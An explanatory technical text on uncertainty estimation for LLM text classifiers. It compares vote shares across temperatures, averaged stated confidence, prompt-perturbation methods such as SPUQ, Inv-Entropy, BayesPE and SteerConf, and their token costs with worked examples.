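A label with a probability of 0.80 at temperature 1 has a probability of 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and 0.67 at temperature 2. Four runs would all agree 78% of the time at temperature 0.5, 41% at 1 and 21% at 2. The model's knowledge is the same in each case, so a vote share means little unless we know the temperature. With two labels, changing the temperature never changes the order of the texts by probability, so given enough draws it would affect calibration but not ranking. With only a few draws, a low temperature also harms the ranking, because most texts tie with a vote share of 1.00.

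In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters ten times on each of 296 open-ended questions at ten temperatures. The average vote share fell from 66% at a temperature of 0.2 to 30% at 2.0, while accuracy stayed near 37% up to about 1.6. The lowest setting therefore made the model look far more reliable than it was. Because vote share depends on temperature, the acceptance threshold needs to be chosen again whenever the temperature changes.

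### How many draws

With four draws and two labels, the only possible majority scores are 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. A user who wants to accept labels scored at least 0.90 can accept only the unanimous ones.

The scores are also noisy. If a model returns a given label with probability $p$, the standard error of that label's share over $n$ draws is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table shows this for $p = 0.8$. The last column gives the average majority score for a text on which the model is evenly split between two labels.

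| Draws | Possible majority scores, two labels | Standard error at 0.8 | Average score for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 26 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws. The last column is always above 0.50 because the majority method picks whichever label has the most votes, so chance differences can only raise the score. The fixed-label share does not have this bias, as long as the fixed answer is not itself counted as a vote.

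### Unanimous errors

Running the prompt more times gives a better estimate of how often the model returns a label, but this may be very different from how often that label is correct. Suppose a model gives the wrong label for a certain review 95% of the time. Five runs will all return the wrong label with probability $0.95^5$, or 77%. Twenty runs will be unanimous only 36% of the time, but the wrong label's vote share will still be close to 0.95.

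In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) looked for such errors in 265,000 answers collected by 53 members of a graduate computer science course. They drew 50 answers per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1, at a temperature of 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and from AIME, a mathematics competition. On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 reached a vote share of at least 0.80 in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini reached that share in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. The full model therefore gave more consistent answers than mini, although the two were about equally accurate overall.

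Many of these errors were stable. For 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, everyone who ran the question got a wrong answer with high agreement, even though they had written their own prompts. Ding notes that a few of the questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer listed as correct, which would make the model look worse than it is. A smaller test with three Claude models showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had a vote share of at least 0.80 on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for the less consistent Claude Sonnet 4.6.

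Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content across all the orders for only 35% of the questions. A classification prompt also lists its labels in some order, and repeating the prompt unchanged cannot show whether that order affects the result. Altering the prompt between runs, as SPUQ does, is one way to check.

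### Votes spread over many labels

When there are more than two labels, the vote share doesn't show how the remaining votes are split. Suppose six of ten runs assign a message to billing. The vote share is 0.60 whether the other four all assign it to refunds or each assign it to a different department.

Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, summarise the votes with their entropy, which is higher when they are more spread out:

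$$U = -\sum_y \frac{n_y}{n} \log \frac{n_y}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.67 if the other four votes all go to refunds and 1.23 if they go to four departments. The four-department split therefore counts as more uncertain, although billing has a clearer lead there. Entropy may rank texts better or worse than the majority share, depending on the task. With two labels, both measures always rank texts the same way, so there is no reason to prefer entropy.

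### Averaging stated confidence

The user can also ask for a confidence score in every run and average the scores, which is called mean verbalised confidence. For text classification, Merdjanovska and colleagues used the prompt that asks for one label and a percentage, ran it four times at a temperature of 1 and averaged the percentages.

When the runs disagree, the user has to decide what to do with the confidence attached to the losing label. Suppose four runs return "negative" at 95%, 85% and 90%, and "positive" at 60%. The vote share is 0.75, and there are at least three ways to use the percentages:

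- The mean of all four is 0.825. This includes the 60% for "positive" in the score for "negative".
- The mean over the runs that chose the majority label is 0.90. This leaves out the dissenting run altogether.
- *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) divides the confidence given to the majority answer by the total confidence, which gives 270/330, or 0.82.

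Disagreement between runs may not affect the two means at all. If two runs return "negative" and two return "positive", all with 95% confidence, both means are 0.95, while the third method gives 0.50. But the third method gives 1.00 whenever the runs are unanimous, even if the stated confidence in each run is only 55%.

Averaging produces more distinct scores than a vote share does. If the stated values are multiples of five between 60 and 100, a single run has nine possible scores, while the average of four runs has 33, in steps of 1.25 percentage points. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured this effect on four classification datasets. With Qwen3-32B, the five most common values made up 92% of single-run scores, 93% of top-2 scores and 45% of four-run averages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 96%, 95% and 42%. For the vote share, the figure had to be 100%, since four draws can produce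 at most four different values. Averaging doesn't remove the overconfidence of the stated values, because the average of several numbers that are too high is also too high.

### When extra runs stop helping

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how much each method gains from extra runs when the model reasons at length before it answers. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. Three tasks were in mathematics, eight in other STEM subjects and six in a group labelled humanities, which included law and business. For each question they generated ten answers with stated confidence, then repeatedly sampled from these ten to estimate results for fewer runs.

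The combined score is half the vote share plus half the mean stated confidence of the runs that gave the majority answer, so the review above would get (0.75 + 0.90)/2 = 0.825. The table shows AUROC, averaged over models and tasks.

| Tasks | Score | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Vote share | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
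| | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| STEM | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Vote share | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Vote share | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, the combined score from two runs ranked answers better than either score alone did with eight. Increasing the number of runs from two to eight improved the combined score's ranking by 0.042 in mathematics but only about 0.02 in the other two groups. The exact weights hardly mattered, as long as both scores had some influence.

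The combination probably works so well with two runs because the stated confidence breaks ties in the vote share. With two runs, the vote share can only be 0.50, when the runs disagree, or 1.00, when they agree, so all the questions within each group are tied. Del and colleagues also found that the two scores ranked questions more alike as the number of runs grew, which fits the shrinking gains.

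On average, stated confidence scored higher than the vote share at every number of runs. With eight runs, though, the vote share did better on four of the 17 tasks. The differences were tiny in physics and engineering, but the vote share scored 0.668 against 0.594 in law and 0.900 against 0.817 on AIME, where there were only 60 questions. Extra runs also made the answers slightly more accurate. From one run to eight, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.9% in mathematics and from 65.9% to 67.7% in the humanities. A second run alone did not help, because the researchers broke ties at random.

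With other models, agreement between answers has outperformed stated confidence. On GSM8K, Nan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.891 for agreement and 0.636 for stated confidence with Llama3-8B-Instruct, and 0.824 against 0.663 with GPT-4o. For the three reasoning models on the same problems, eight runs gave 0.707 for the vote share and 0.775 for stated confidence. Long reasoning may explain part of the difference. Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort, with the same total number of tokens, and found that the vote share was markedly weaker at high effort.

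The vote share can be less informative in text classification than in either study. Agreement between runs is good evidence that the answer to a mathematics problem is right, because mistaken runs can arrive at many different wrong numbers. It is weaker evidence when there are only two labels, because every mistaken run returns the same wrong label.

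## Sampling with altered prompts: SPUQ

SPUQ alters the prompt between runs because repeating the same prompt cannot expose an error that the model makes almost every time. If the label changes with the wording, the user has a reason to doubt it.

### Making the altered inputs

SPUQ starts from the original prompt $x_0$ and temperature $T_0$ and makes $k$ altered inputs, each consisting of a prompt $x_i$ and a temperature $T_i$. It sends these to the model along with the original input. A formula then combines the $k+1$ answers, $y_0$ to $y_k$, into a confidence score for the original answer, $y_0$.

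Gao and colleagues tried three ways of altering the prompt. For paraphrases, they asked ChatGPT for all $k$ rewordings in one request and told it to keep questions as questions. For "dummy tokens", they added characters with little meaning, such as a line break, an ellipsis or an extra question mark, to the beginning or end of the prompt. With chat models, they also replaced the system message, which sets the model's general role, with a random one from a short list. For example, "You are a helpful assistant" might become "You are a friendly assistant" or an empty message.

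They also altered the temperature, either by the same amount for every run or at random. Raising it by a fixed amount improved calibration, but random temperatures did not.

A classifier's prompt contains an instruction and a text to classify, and the user has to decide which to alter. Paraphrasing the text can change its correct label. For example, "Too much of the humor falls flat" might become "some of the jokes don't land", which is milder. Even adding an ellipsis can matter, because "a great film..." may sound sarcastic. Rewording only the instruction avoids this problem, and the user can write the rewordings once and reuse them for every text, but this doesn't test whether the label depends on how the review is phrased. SPUQ's alterations also leave the order of the labels unchanged, so a user worried about the order effects that Ding found would have to shuffle the labels as well.

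### From answers to a score

The main formula compares the original answer with each of the others:

$$c_{\text{inter}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Here $s(y_0, y_i)$ is the similarity between two answers. The weight $w_i$ is the similarity between the altered prompt and the original, so paraphrases further from the original get less weight. For free-text answers, Gao and colleagues compared three similarity measures and got the best results with RougeL, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order.

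For labels, similarity is measured by exact match, which is 1 if the two labels are the same and 0 if they differ. With equal weights, the score is the fraction of altered prompts for which the model returns the original label. Exact match cannot supply the weights, because an altered prompt never matches the original and every weight would be 0. A classifier therefore needs either equal weights or a separate similarity measure for the prompts.

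Gao and colleagues illustrate the method with a yes/no question for GPT-3: "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" The correct answer is "Yes", since Jay-Z is more than 17 years older, but GPT-3 answered "No" with a probability of 92%. The table shows the results for four paraphrases of the question. The weights in the last column are made up for illustration.

| Paraphrase begins | Answer | Same as original? | Probability of answer | Illustrative weight |
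|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it likely that" | Yes | No | 83% | 0.9 |
| "Will Jay-Z hit" | No | Yes | 97% | 0.8 |
| "Before Kendrick Lamar" | Yes | No | 94% | 0.7 |
| "Is it possible that" | No | Yes | 95% | 0.6 |

Two of the four answers match the original, so the equally weighted score is 0.50. With the illustrative weights, it is (0.8 + 0.6)/(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6) = 1.4/3.0, or 0.47. Repeating the original prompt would have given a score of about 0.92 on average, so the paraphrases made the wrong answer look much less certain.

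SPUQ is a fixed-label method, however, so it does not correct the "No" prediction. A majority vote over all five answers would also have kept "No", by three to two. Gao and colleagues describe majority voting as a special case of their formula, in which the most common answer replaces $y_0$ and all the weights are 1. The match isn't exact, because the formula leaves out the answer it is scoring, so three votes out of five would score 2/4 rather than 3/5.

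The second formula combines confidence scores from within each run:

$$c_{\text{intra}} = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k} c(x_i, y_i)$$

The score $c(x_i, y_i)$ can be a token probability or a verbalised confidence. To get a verbalised confidence, Gao and colleagues prompted the model after each answer for either a number from 0 to 1 or one of the words "low", "medium" and "high", which they converted to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

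This formula can hide disagreement between labels. In the Jay-Z example, the five probabilities average 0.92, although two of them belong to "Yes". Averaging the probability of the original label, "No", avoids this. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, that probability is 0.92, 0.17, 0.97, 0.06 and 0.95 in the five runs, which averages 0.61. Gao and colleagues found that neither formula was best in every test and recommend trying both. For a classifier, comparing the runs is safer unless the user averages the original label's probability.

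With five altered prompts and equal weights, the first formula has only six possible scores. Unequal weights allow more, because the score then depends on which labels disagree with the original as well as how many. But the score is still 1.00 whenever all the labels agree, so on an easy task most texts would be tied at the top.

### The original experiments

Gao and colleagues tested SPUQ on GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM2 and PaLM2-Chat. Two of their five datasets, BoolQ and StrategyQA, resemble binary classification because they consist of yes/no questions. StrategyQA's questions usually require several steps of reasoning. The other three datasets, TruthfulQA, CoQA (conversational questions) and XSUM (news articles to summarise), called for free text.

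SPUQ was compared with repeated sampling, verbalised confidence and, for GPT-3 only, token probabilities. On the four question-answering datasets, SPUQ usually had the lowest ECE. It reduced the error by about half on average, and by 30% to 70% depending on the model and dataset. On XSUM with GPT-3, the ECE was 0.214 for SPUQ, 0.393 for repeated sampling and 0.386 for token probabilities. With ChatGPT, it was 0.209 for SPUQ and 0.406 for repeated sampling.

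In the verbalised baseline, the model was prompted to rate its confidence in a single answer with one number or one word, not to list alternatives. The experiments therefore do not compare SPUQ with verbalised top-k.

The size of the improvement also depends on the unweighted form of ECE that Gao and colleagues used. Suppose 95 of 100 predictions have a score of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.90, while the other five have a score of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.20. The usual ECE is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.11, but the unweighted version is 0.20, because the five predictions count as much as the other 95. SPUQ's scores were more evenly spread than those from repeated sampling, so fewer of its bins may have been nearly empty, which could have made its advantage look larger or smaller than it would with the usual formula.

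Gao and colleagues also report the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which was highest for SPUQ in most cases. This is useful evidence because subtracting the same amount from every score would lower an overconfident model's ECE without changing the correlation. The correlation improved as they added altered prompts, but levelled off at around $k = 5$. They did not report AUROC.

Gao and colleagues chose SPUQ's many settings with labelled data. They drew 30 examples at random as a development set, picked the combination of temperature, prompt alteration and formula with the lowest ECE, and then tested it. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. The test ECE varied little, with a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, three of the five development sets led to the choice of paraphrases, RougeL and a temperature 0.3 above the original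 0.7. This choice gave a test ECE of 0.082. The other two sets led to a temperature increase of 1.3, once with paraphrases and once with dummy tokens, and a test ECE of about 0.10.

Paraphrasing had the lowest ECE of the three prompt alterations in more than half of the tests, so it is a sensible default. A user with even a small labelled set can check the alternatives, but a user with no labels would have to choose the settings without testing them and might not get the same improvement.

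### Does a changed answer reveal missing knowledge?

Gao and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to SPUQ's ability to detect epistemic uncertainty. The Jay-Z example fits this explanation, but answers can change for several other reasons.

A paraphrase may ask a different question from the original. A well-informed model might answer differently when "Will" is changed to "Is it possible that" or "Is it likely that". In this case, though, GPT-3's answers contradict each other however strictly we read the questions. One answer was that Jay-Z was likely to turn 60 first, and another was that this was impossible.

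The weights are meant to limit the influence of bad paraphrases, but word overlap is a poor measure of meaning. The sentences "the film is not worth seeing" and "the film is worth seeing" have opposite meanings but a RougeL score of 0.91. "I would skip this movie" means the same as the first sentence but shares no words with it, so its score is 0. Weighting paraphrased reviews this way could give more weight to a paraphrase that reverses the original meaning than to one that preserves it.

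Temperature is a more serious problem for the explanation. As with repeated sampling, raising it lowers the average score without changing the model. The score falls equally for right and wrong labels that start with the same probability. If the model is overconfident, the lower average alone can reduce ECE.

Raising the temperature was part of SPUQ in these experiments, and all five settings chosen for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA included it. The repeated-sampling baseline kept the original temperature. Measuring how much the altered prompts contributed would require comparing SPUQ with repeated sampling at the same raised temperature. Gao and colleagues report that altering the prompt and altering the temperature both played a significant role, but their headline reduction of about half combines the two. Wang and Zhang also used a high temperature when they tested SPUQ, with four rewritten versions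 of each question.

Ambiguous texts create another difficulty. If a review balances praise and criticism evenly, a small change in the prompt may change the label. The answers then vary because the text is ambiguous, not because the model lacks knowledge. Missing knowledge can also produce stable answers. If a review compares a new film with a notorious flop that the model has never heard of, every paraphrase still contains the unfamiliar title, so the model may return "positive" each time. SPUQ then gives a high confidence score to an error caused by missing knowledge, which it was supposed to detect.

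Running each version of the prompt more than once would at least separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. Let $p_i$ be the probability that version $i$ returns "negative", and let $\bar p$ be the average over $m$ versions. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The first term on the right measures randomness within each version, and the second measures differences between versions. Suppose four versions return "negative" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, and the total of 0.25 splits into 0.09 for randomness and 0.16 for wording. If all four probabilities were 0.5, the total would still be 0.25, all from randomness. SPUQ runs each version once, so one set of answers could have come from either situation.

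### The mathematical case for altering prompts

*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives a more careful argument for altering prompts. It starts from a simplified case in which a prompt is a point $x$ in space and the output is a single number. The function $f^*$ gives the true output, and $\hat f$ gives the model's. We don't know $f^*$, but we know some changes to the input that should leave its value unchanged, such as a rewording that preserves the meaning.

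If we make small random changes of this kind, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl[\hat f(x')\bigr] \approx \lVert \nabla \hat f(x_0)\rVert^2 \sin^2\theta$$

Here $x'$ is the altered input. The gradient $\nabla \hat f(x_0)$ points in the direction of the fastest increase in the model's output, and $\theta$ is the angle between this gradient and that of the true function. If the two gradients point in the same direction, the model's output stays almost constant when the true output does. Otherwise, the model is responding to changes in the input that shouldn't affect its output.

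For example, let $x_1$ represent the sentiment of a review and $x_2$ its style, and suppose the true score depends only on sentiment, so $f^* = x_1$. If the model's score is $\hat f = x_1 + 0.5x_2$, changing only the style produces scores with a variance of $0.25\sigma^2$. This variance shows that the model depends on style, and we can measure it without knowing any review's correct score.

Instability is evidence that something is wrong, but a stable answer can still be wrong. If the model's score were $x_1 + 5$, changing the style would have no effect, yet every score would be wrong by 5. A model with the sign reversed, $\hat f = -x_1$, would be just as stable, because the sine of 180 degrees is also 0. The result assumes smooth numerical outputs and changes that preserve the true value exactly. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it oversimplifies language models and that real paraphrases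 may change the meaning.

Their own method, also called Inv-Entropy, takes this drift into account. It measures the similarity between every pair of prompts and between every pair of answers, then divides each row of similarities by its total to get two tables of probabilities, $P_x$ and $P_y$. Multiplying them gives the probability that answer $j$ came from prompt $i$:

$$P(x_i \mid y_j) = \sum_k P_y[j,k]\,P_x[k,i]$$

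The uncertainty score is $-\sum_i P(x_i \mid y_i)\log P(x_i \mid y_i)$. It is high when similar prompts lead to different answers, or when different prompts lead to similar ones. The prompts need to differ noticeably, because if the similarity measure treated them all as identical, the score would be the same whatever the model answered. Adding a tab or a line break would therefore be of little use.

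Song and colleagues used nine paraphrases of each question and ran every version several times. They argue that paraphrases capture epistemic uncertainty and that repeated runs capture the randomness of the output. In tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, repeated runs helped most on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, where they raised the AUROC of Inv-Entropy from 0.604 to 0.780. On the other four datasets, which called for free-text answers, they raised it by 0.018 to 0.045. The best rival method on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.648, but SPUQ was not tested.

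The difference on MMLU suggests that one run per paraphrase may be too few when the model chooses from a fixed list of answers. But Inv-Entropy combines the answers differently from SPUQ, so SPUQ might benefit less from extra runs.

Song and colleagues also replaced the paraphrases with more aggressive alterations. A program swapped keywords for synonyms or for broader or narrower terms, deleted some words, and recombined parts of the resulting sentences, stopping when they became too unlike the original. The change raised AUROC for both models on all three datasets in the comparison, even though such edits are more likely than paraphrases to change the meaning. Alterations may therefore be useful without preserving meaning perfectly. In sentiment classification, though, it would be risky to alter the text being classified this way, because deleting a single "not" could reverse the correct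 label.

### A later test on multiple-choice questions

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional-Level Uncertainty Quantification for Calibrated Fine-Tuning on LLMs*, ran SPUQ on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with public weights. They used four multiple-choice datasets: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and ClimateQA (climate science). The table compares SPUQ's ECE with that of the unmodified model's token probabilities and that of UQ4CT, the method the paper proposes.

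| Dataset | Token probabilities | SPUQ | UQ4CT | Accuracy with SPUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.138 | 0.108 | 0.040 | 0.867 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.113 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.739 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.114 | 0.089 | 0.033 | 0.740 |
| ClimateQA | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.678 |

Niu and colleagues conclude that combining answers from altered prompts does not calibrate confidence adequately, especially in smaller models. This is harsh, given that SPUQ reduced ECE by 21% on ARC-Easy, 35% on ARC-Challenge and 22% on OpenBookQA, though it left ECE almost unchanged on ClimateQA. UQ4CT did much better, but it required fine-tuning the model on labelled examples from each dataset, with a training objective that rewarded calibrated confidence. SPUQ doesn't change the model, and users who can reach a model only through an online service usually can't apply UQ4CT.

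The improvements are still smaller than the average of about half that Gao and colleagues reported. The two studies use different models, tasks and formulas for ECE (Niu and colleagues weight the bins in the usual way), so we can't tell which difference accounts for the gap. Niu and colleagues don't report how many altered prompts they used. They also don't report an AUROC for SPUQ, so we can't tell how well its scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

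### Weighting instructions by their past performance

SPUQ gives more weight to prompts that resemble the original. But the original may not be the best prompt, and a user with some labelled texts can measure how well each version works. Tonolini, Aletras and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, developed a method called BayesPE that does this for text classification. It combines several instructions with the same meaning:

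$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(y \mid x, a_i)$$

Here $x$ is the text, $a_i$ is one of the instructions, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The user keeps the label with the highest combined probability and uses that probability as the confidence score.

The weights come from a small labelled set. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes the objective as having two parts. The first favours instructions under which the model gave the correct labels a high probability. The second favours spreading the weight over several instructions, so that the result does not depend too heavily on one of them. In the standard form of such an objective, the user maximises

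$$\sum_i w_i L_i - \sum_i w_i \log w_i$$

where $L_i$ is the total log-probability of the correct labels under instruction $i$. The solution makes each weight proportional to $e^{L_i}$. Small differences between instructions therefore add up quickly. Suppose that, over 100 labelled texts, the average log-probability of the correct label is −0.30 with one instruction and −0.32 with another. The totals differ by 2, so the first instruction gets about 7.4 times the weight of the second.

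A tutorial that Amazon (2024) published with the code applies BayesPE to customer reviews of household appliances. It uses Mistral-7B-Instruct to label each review "negative" or "positive". Nine instructions express the same task in slightly different words, for example by replacing "classify" with "categorize" or "determine". The program learns their weights from 100 labelled reviews. It can then save time by running only the instructions with the highest weights, such as the best five. The review never changes, so paraphrasing cannot reverse its sentiment.

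Tonolini and colleagues found that BayesPE was significantly better calibrated than several other methods on a range of text classification tasks, both with and without labelled examples in the prompt. This is more direct evidence about classification than the original SPUQ experiments. But BayesPE needs the probability of each label, which many services withhold, even though the paper's title describes the models as black boxes. A user who sees only text could count each instruction's label as a vote, multiplied by that instruction's weight. This would resemble SPUQ with learned weights, but the published results don't show how well it would work.

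*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* treats the variation between BayesPE's instructions as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, as Gao and colleagues do for SPUQ. The same objections apply, since the label of an ambiguous review may also depend on the instruction. *Textual Bayes*, a later paper, extends the Bayesian approach by treating prompts as parameters of a statistical model and inferring them from a small training set.

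### Pushing the model towards caution or confidence

SPUQ is designed to leave the meaning of the prompt unchanged. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the question the same but varies the rest of the prompt to influence the model's stated confidence. It uses five versions, ranging from "very cautious" to "very confident" with a neutral one in the middle, and each asks for an answer and a confidence score.

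*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) gives the wording of these instructions. The very cautious prompt tells the model that it is making important decisions and should "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". The very confident prompt tells it to do the opposite. The idea is that a model with good grounds for its answer will give similar scores under the different prompts.

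SteerConf multiplies three numbers:

$$c = \mu \times \kappa_{\text{ans}} \times \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

The first is the mean stated confidence, $\mu$. The second, $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$, is the vote share of the most common answer. The third decreases as the standard deviation of the stated confidences, $\sigma$, increases.

Suppose the five prompts give a film review confidences of 0.50, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, and four of them return "negative". The mean is 0.83, the vote share is 0.80 and the third factor is 0.82, so the final score is their product, 0.55. If all five had returned "negative", the score would be 0.68. No factor can exceed 1, so the score cannot exceed the mean stated confidence. This helps with overconfident models, but it could make the scores too low on an easy task.

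Zhou and colleagues then use the final score to choose which of the five answers to return. They calculate where the score lies between the lowest and highest stated confidence, and convert this position into a prompt number. If all five confidences are the same, the calculation divides by zero. A classifier can avoid this step by returning the majority label.

In one test, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 count objects described in a short text. With the neutral prompt, answers at 100% confidence were right only about half the time. With the very cautious prompt alone, answers at 100% were right about 90% of the time, and those at 10% were right about 10% of the time. AUROC rose by 29% and ECE fell by 16%. AUROC would not have risen if the cautious prompt had only lowered every score by the same amount. These gains came from a single request, so a user who already prompts for a confidence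 score could try adding a cautious instruction before paying for five runs.

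## What each method costs

Providers charge separately for input tokens (the prompt) and output tokens (the reply and any reasoning before it). The price of a confidence score therefore depends on how many requests it needs and how long each prompt and reply is.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier's prompt has 400 tokens, 300 of instructions and 100 of text to classify, and the reply is a 5-token label. Asking for one label and a percentage adds 40 input tokens and 5 output tokens. A top-2 prompt adds 60 input tokens and 20 output tokens. SPUQ uses one request to generate five paraphrases of the text (150 input tokens and 500 output tokens), and the model then labels the original and all five paraphrases.

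The table compares each method with a plain request for the label. The price column assumes that an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the ratio for every model on the price list in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*.

| Method | Requests | Input tokens | Output tokens | Relative tokens | Relative price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 400 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top-2 | 1 | 460 | 25 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
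| Vote share, four runs | 4 | 1,600 | 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Mean verbalised confidence, four runs | 4 | 1,760 | 40 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| SPUQ, five paraphrases | 7 | 2,550 | 530 | 7.6 | 12.2 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, 100,000 texts would cost $85 with the label only, $117 with top-2, $340 with four plain runs and $1,040 with SPUQ. SPUQ would therefore cost $923 more than top-2. If a human review costs 50 cents, SPUQ would have to save 1,846 more reviews than top-2 (just under 2% of the texts) to cover the difference. With Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs a twentieth as much, SPUQ would have to save only 93 more.

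### The price of paraphrasing

The paraphrasing request accounts for 51% of SPUQ's price in this example because it generates 500 output tokens, compared with 30 for all six labels. A cheaper model can write the paraphrases. Gao and colleagues used ChatGPT for this regardless of which model they were testing. If Haiku 5.5 wrote the paraphrases and Sonnet 5.5 labelled them, SPUQ would cost 6.3 times as much as a plain label instead of 12.2 times. However, a weaker model may be more likely to change the meaning when it paraphrases.

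Adding punctuation, replacing the system message or changing the temperature doesn't require a request for paraphrases, so SPUQ with five such alterations costs about 6 times as much as a plain label. The cost is the same if the user rewords the instructions once and reuses the five versions for every text. Each alteration adds a run, and Gao and colleagues found little improvement beyond about five, so there is not much reason to pay for more.

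Paraphrasing costs much more when the texts are long. If a 1,000-token complaint replaced the 100-token review and the instructions stayed the same, five paraphrases would take about 5,000 output tokens, and the relative price would rise from 12.2 to about 26. When questions are short and answers are long, paraphrasing adds little to the cost. Wang and Zhang put SPUQ and ordinary repeated sampling in the same "medium" cost category, which is reasonable for their experiments because both methods used five runs and the model wrote out its reasoning each time.

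The number of requests also depends on the formula. Averaging verbalised confidence as Gao and colleagues did takes a second request for every run. Asking for the label and confidence in the same reply avoids the extra request.

### Waiting time

Running requests in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the price. Suppose a reply begins after half a second and then arrives at 100 tokens per second. A plain label then takes 0.55 seconds and a top-2 reply takes 0.75 seconds. Four plain runs take 2.2 seconds in sequence or about 0.55 seconds in parallel. In practice, the parallel runs take a little longer because the user has to wait for the slowest of the four.

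SPUQ takes longer because the model can't label the paraphrases until they exist. Generating 500 tokens takes 5.5 seconds, so the score arrives after about 6 seconds even with all the labelling runs in parallel. Gao and colleagues note that parallel processing can keep the wait from growing with the number of samples. This applies to the labelling runs, but if one request generates all the paraphrases, each additional 100-token paraphrase adds a second. Rewording the instructions in advance reduces SPUQ's wait to that of a plain label. The delay matters for a chat system that has to route a message while the customer waits, but much less for reviews processed overnight.

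### Measured costs

Merdjanovska and colleagues measured token use on their four text classification datasets. They divided each method's total tokens by those of a label-only request, weighting input and output tokens equally. Sampling used four runs, and the comparison did not include SPUQ.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
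| Single stated confidence | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top-2 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Vote share | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Mean verbalised confidence | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

Without reasoning, top-2 used 2.3 times the tokens with Qwen3-32B, compared with 1.2 times in the worked example. The main reason is that the prompts were short. On SST-2, the plain prompt has about 40 words including the review, and the top-2 prompt has about 100, mostly instructions on how to format the two guesses. The number of extra tokens hardly depends on the length of the original prompt, so the relative cost is

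$$1 + \frac{\text{extra tokens}}{\text{tokens for a plain label}}$$

In the worked example, top-2 adds 80 tokens to a 405-token request, making the total 1.2 times as large. Adding the same 80 tokens to a 60-token request would make it 2.3 times as large. A user with long instructions or documents can therefore expect top-2 to use only slightly more tokens than a plain label.

Mean verbalised confidence costs about four times as much as a single stated confidence, because it runs the longer prompt that asks for a confidence four times. The vote share repeats the plain prompt, so it costs about four times as much as running that prompt once, whatever the prompt's length.

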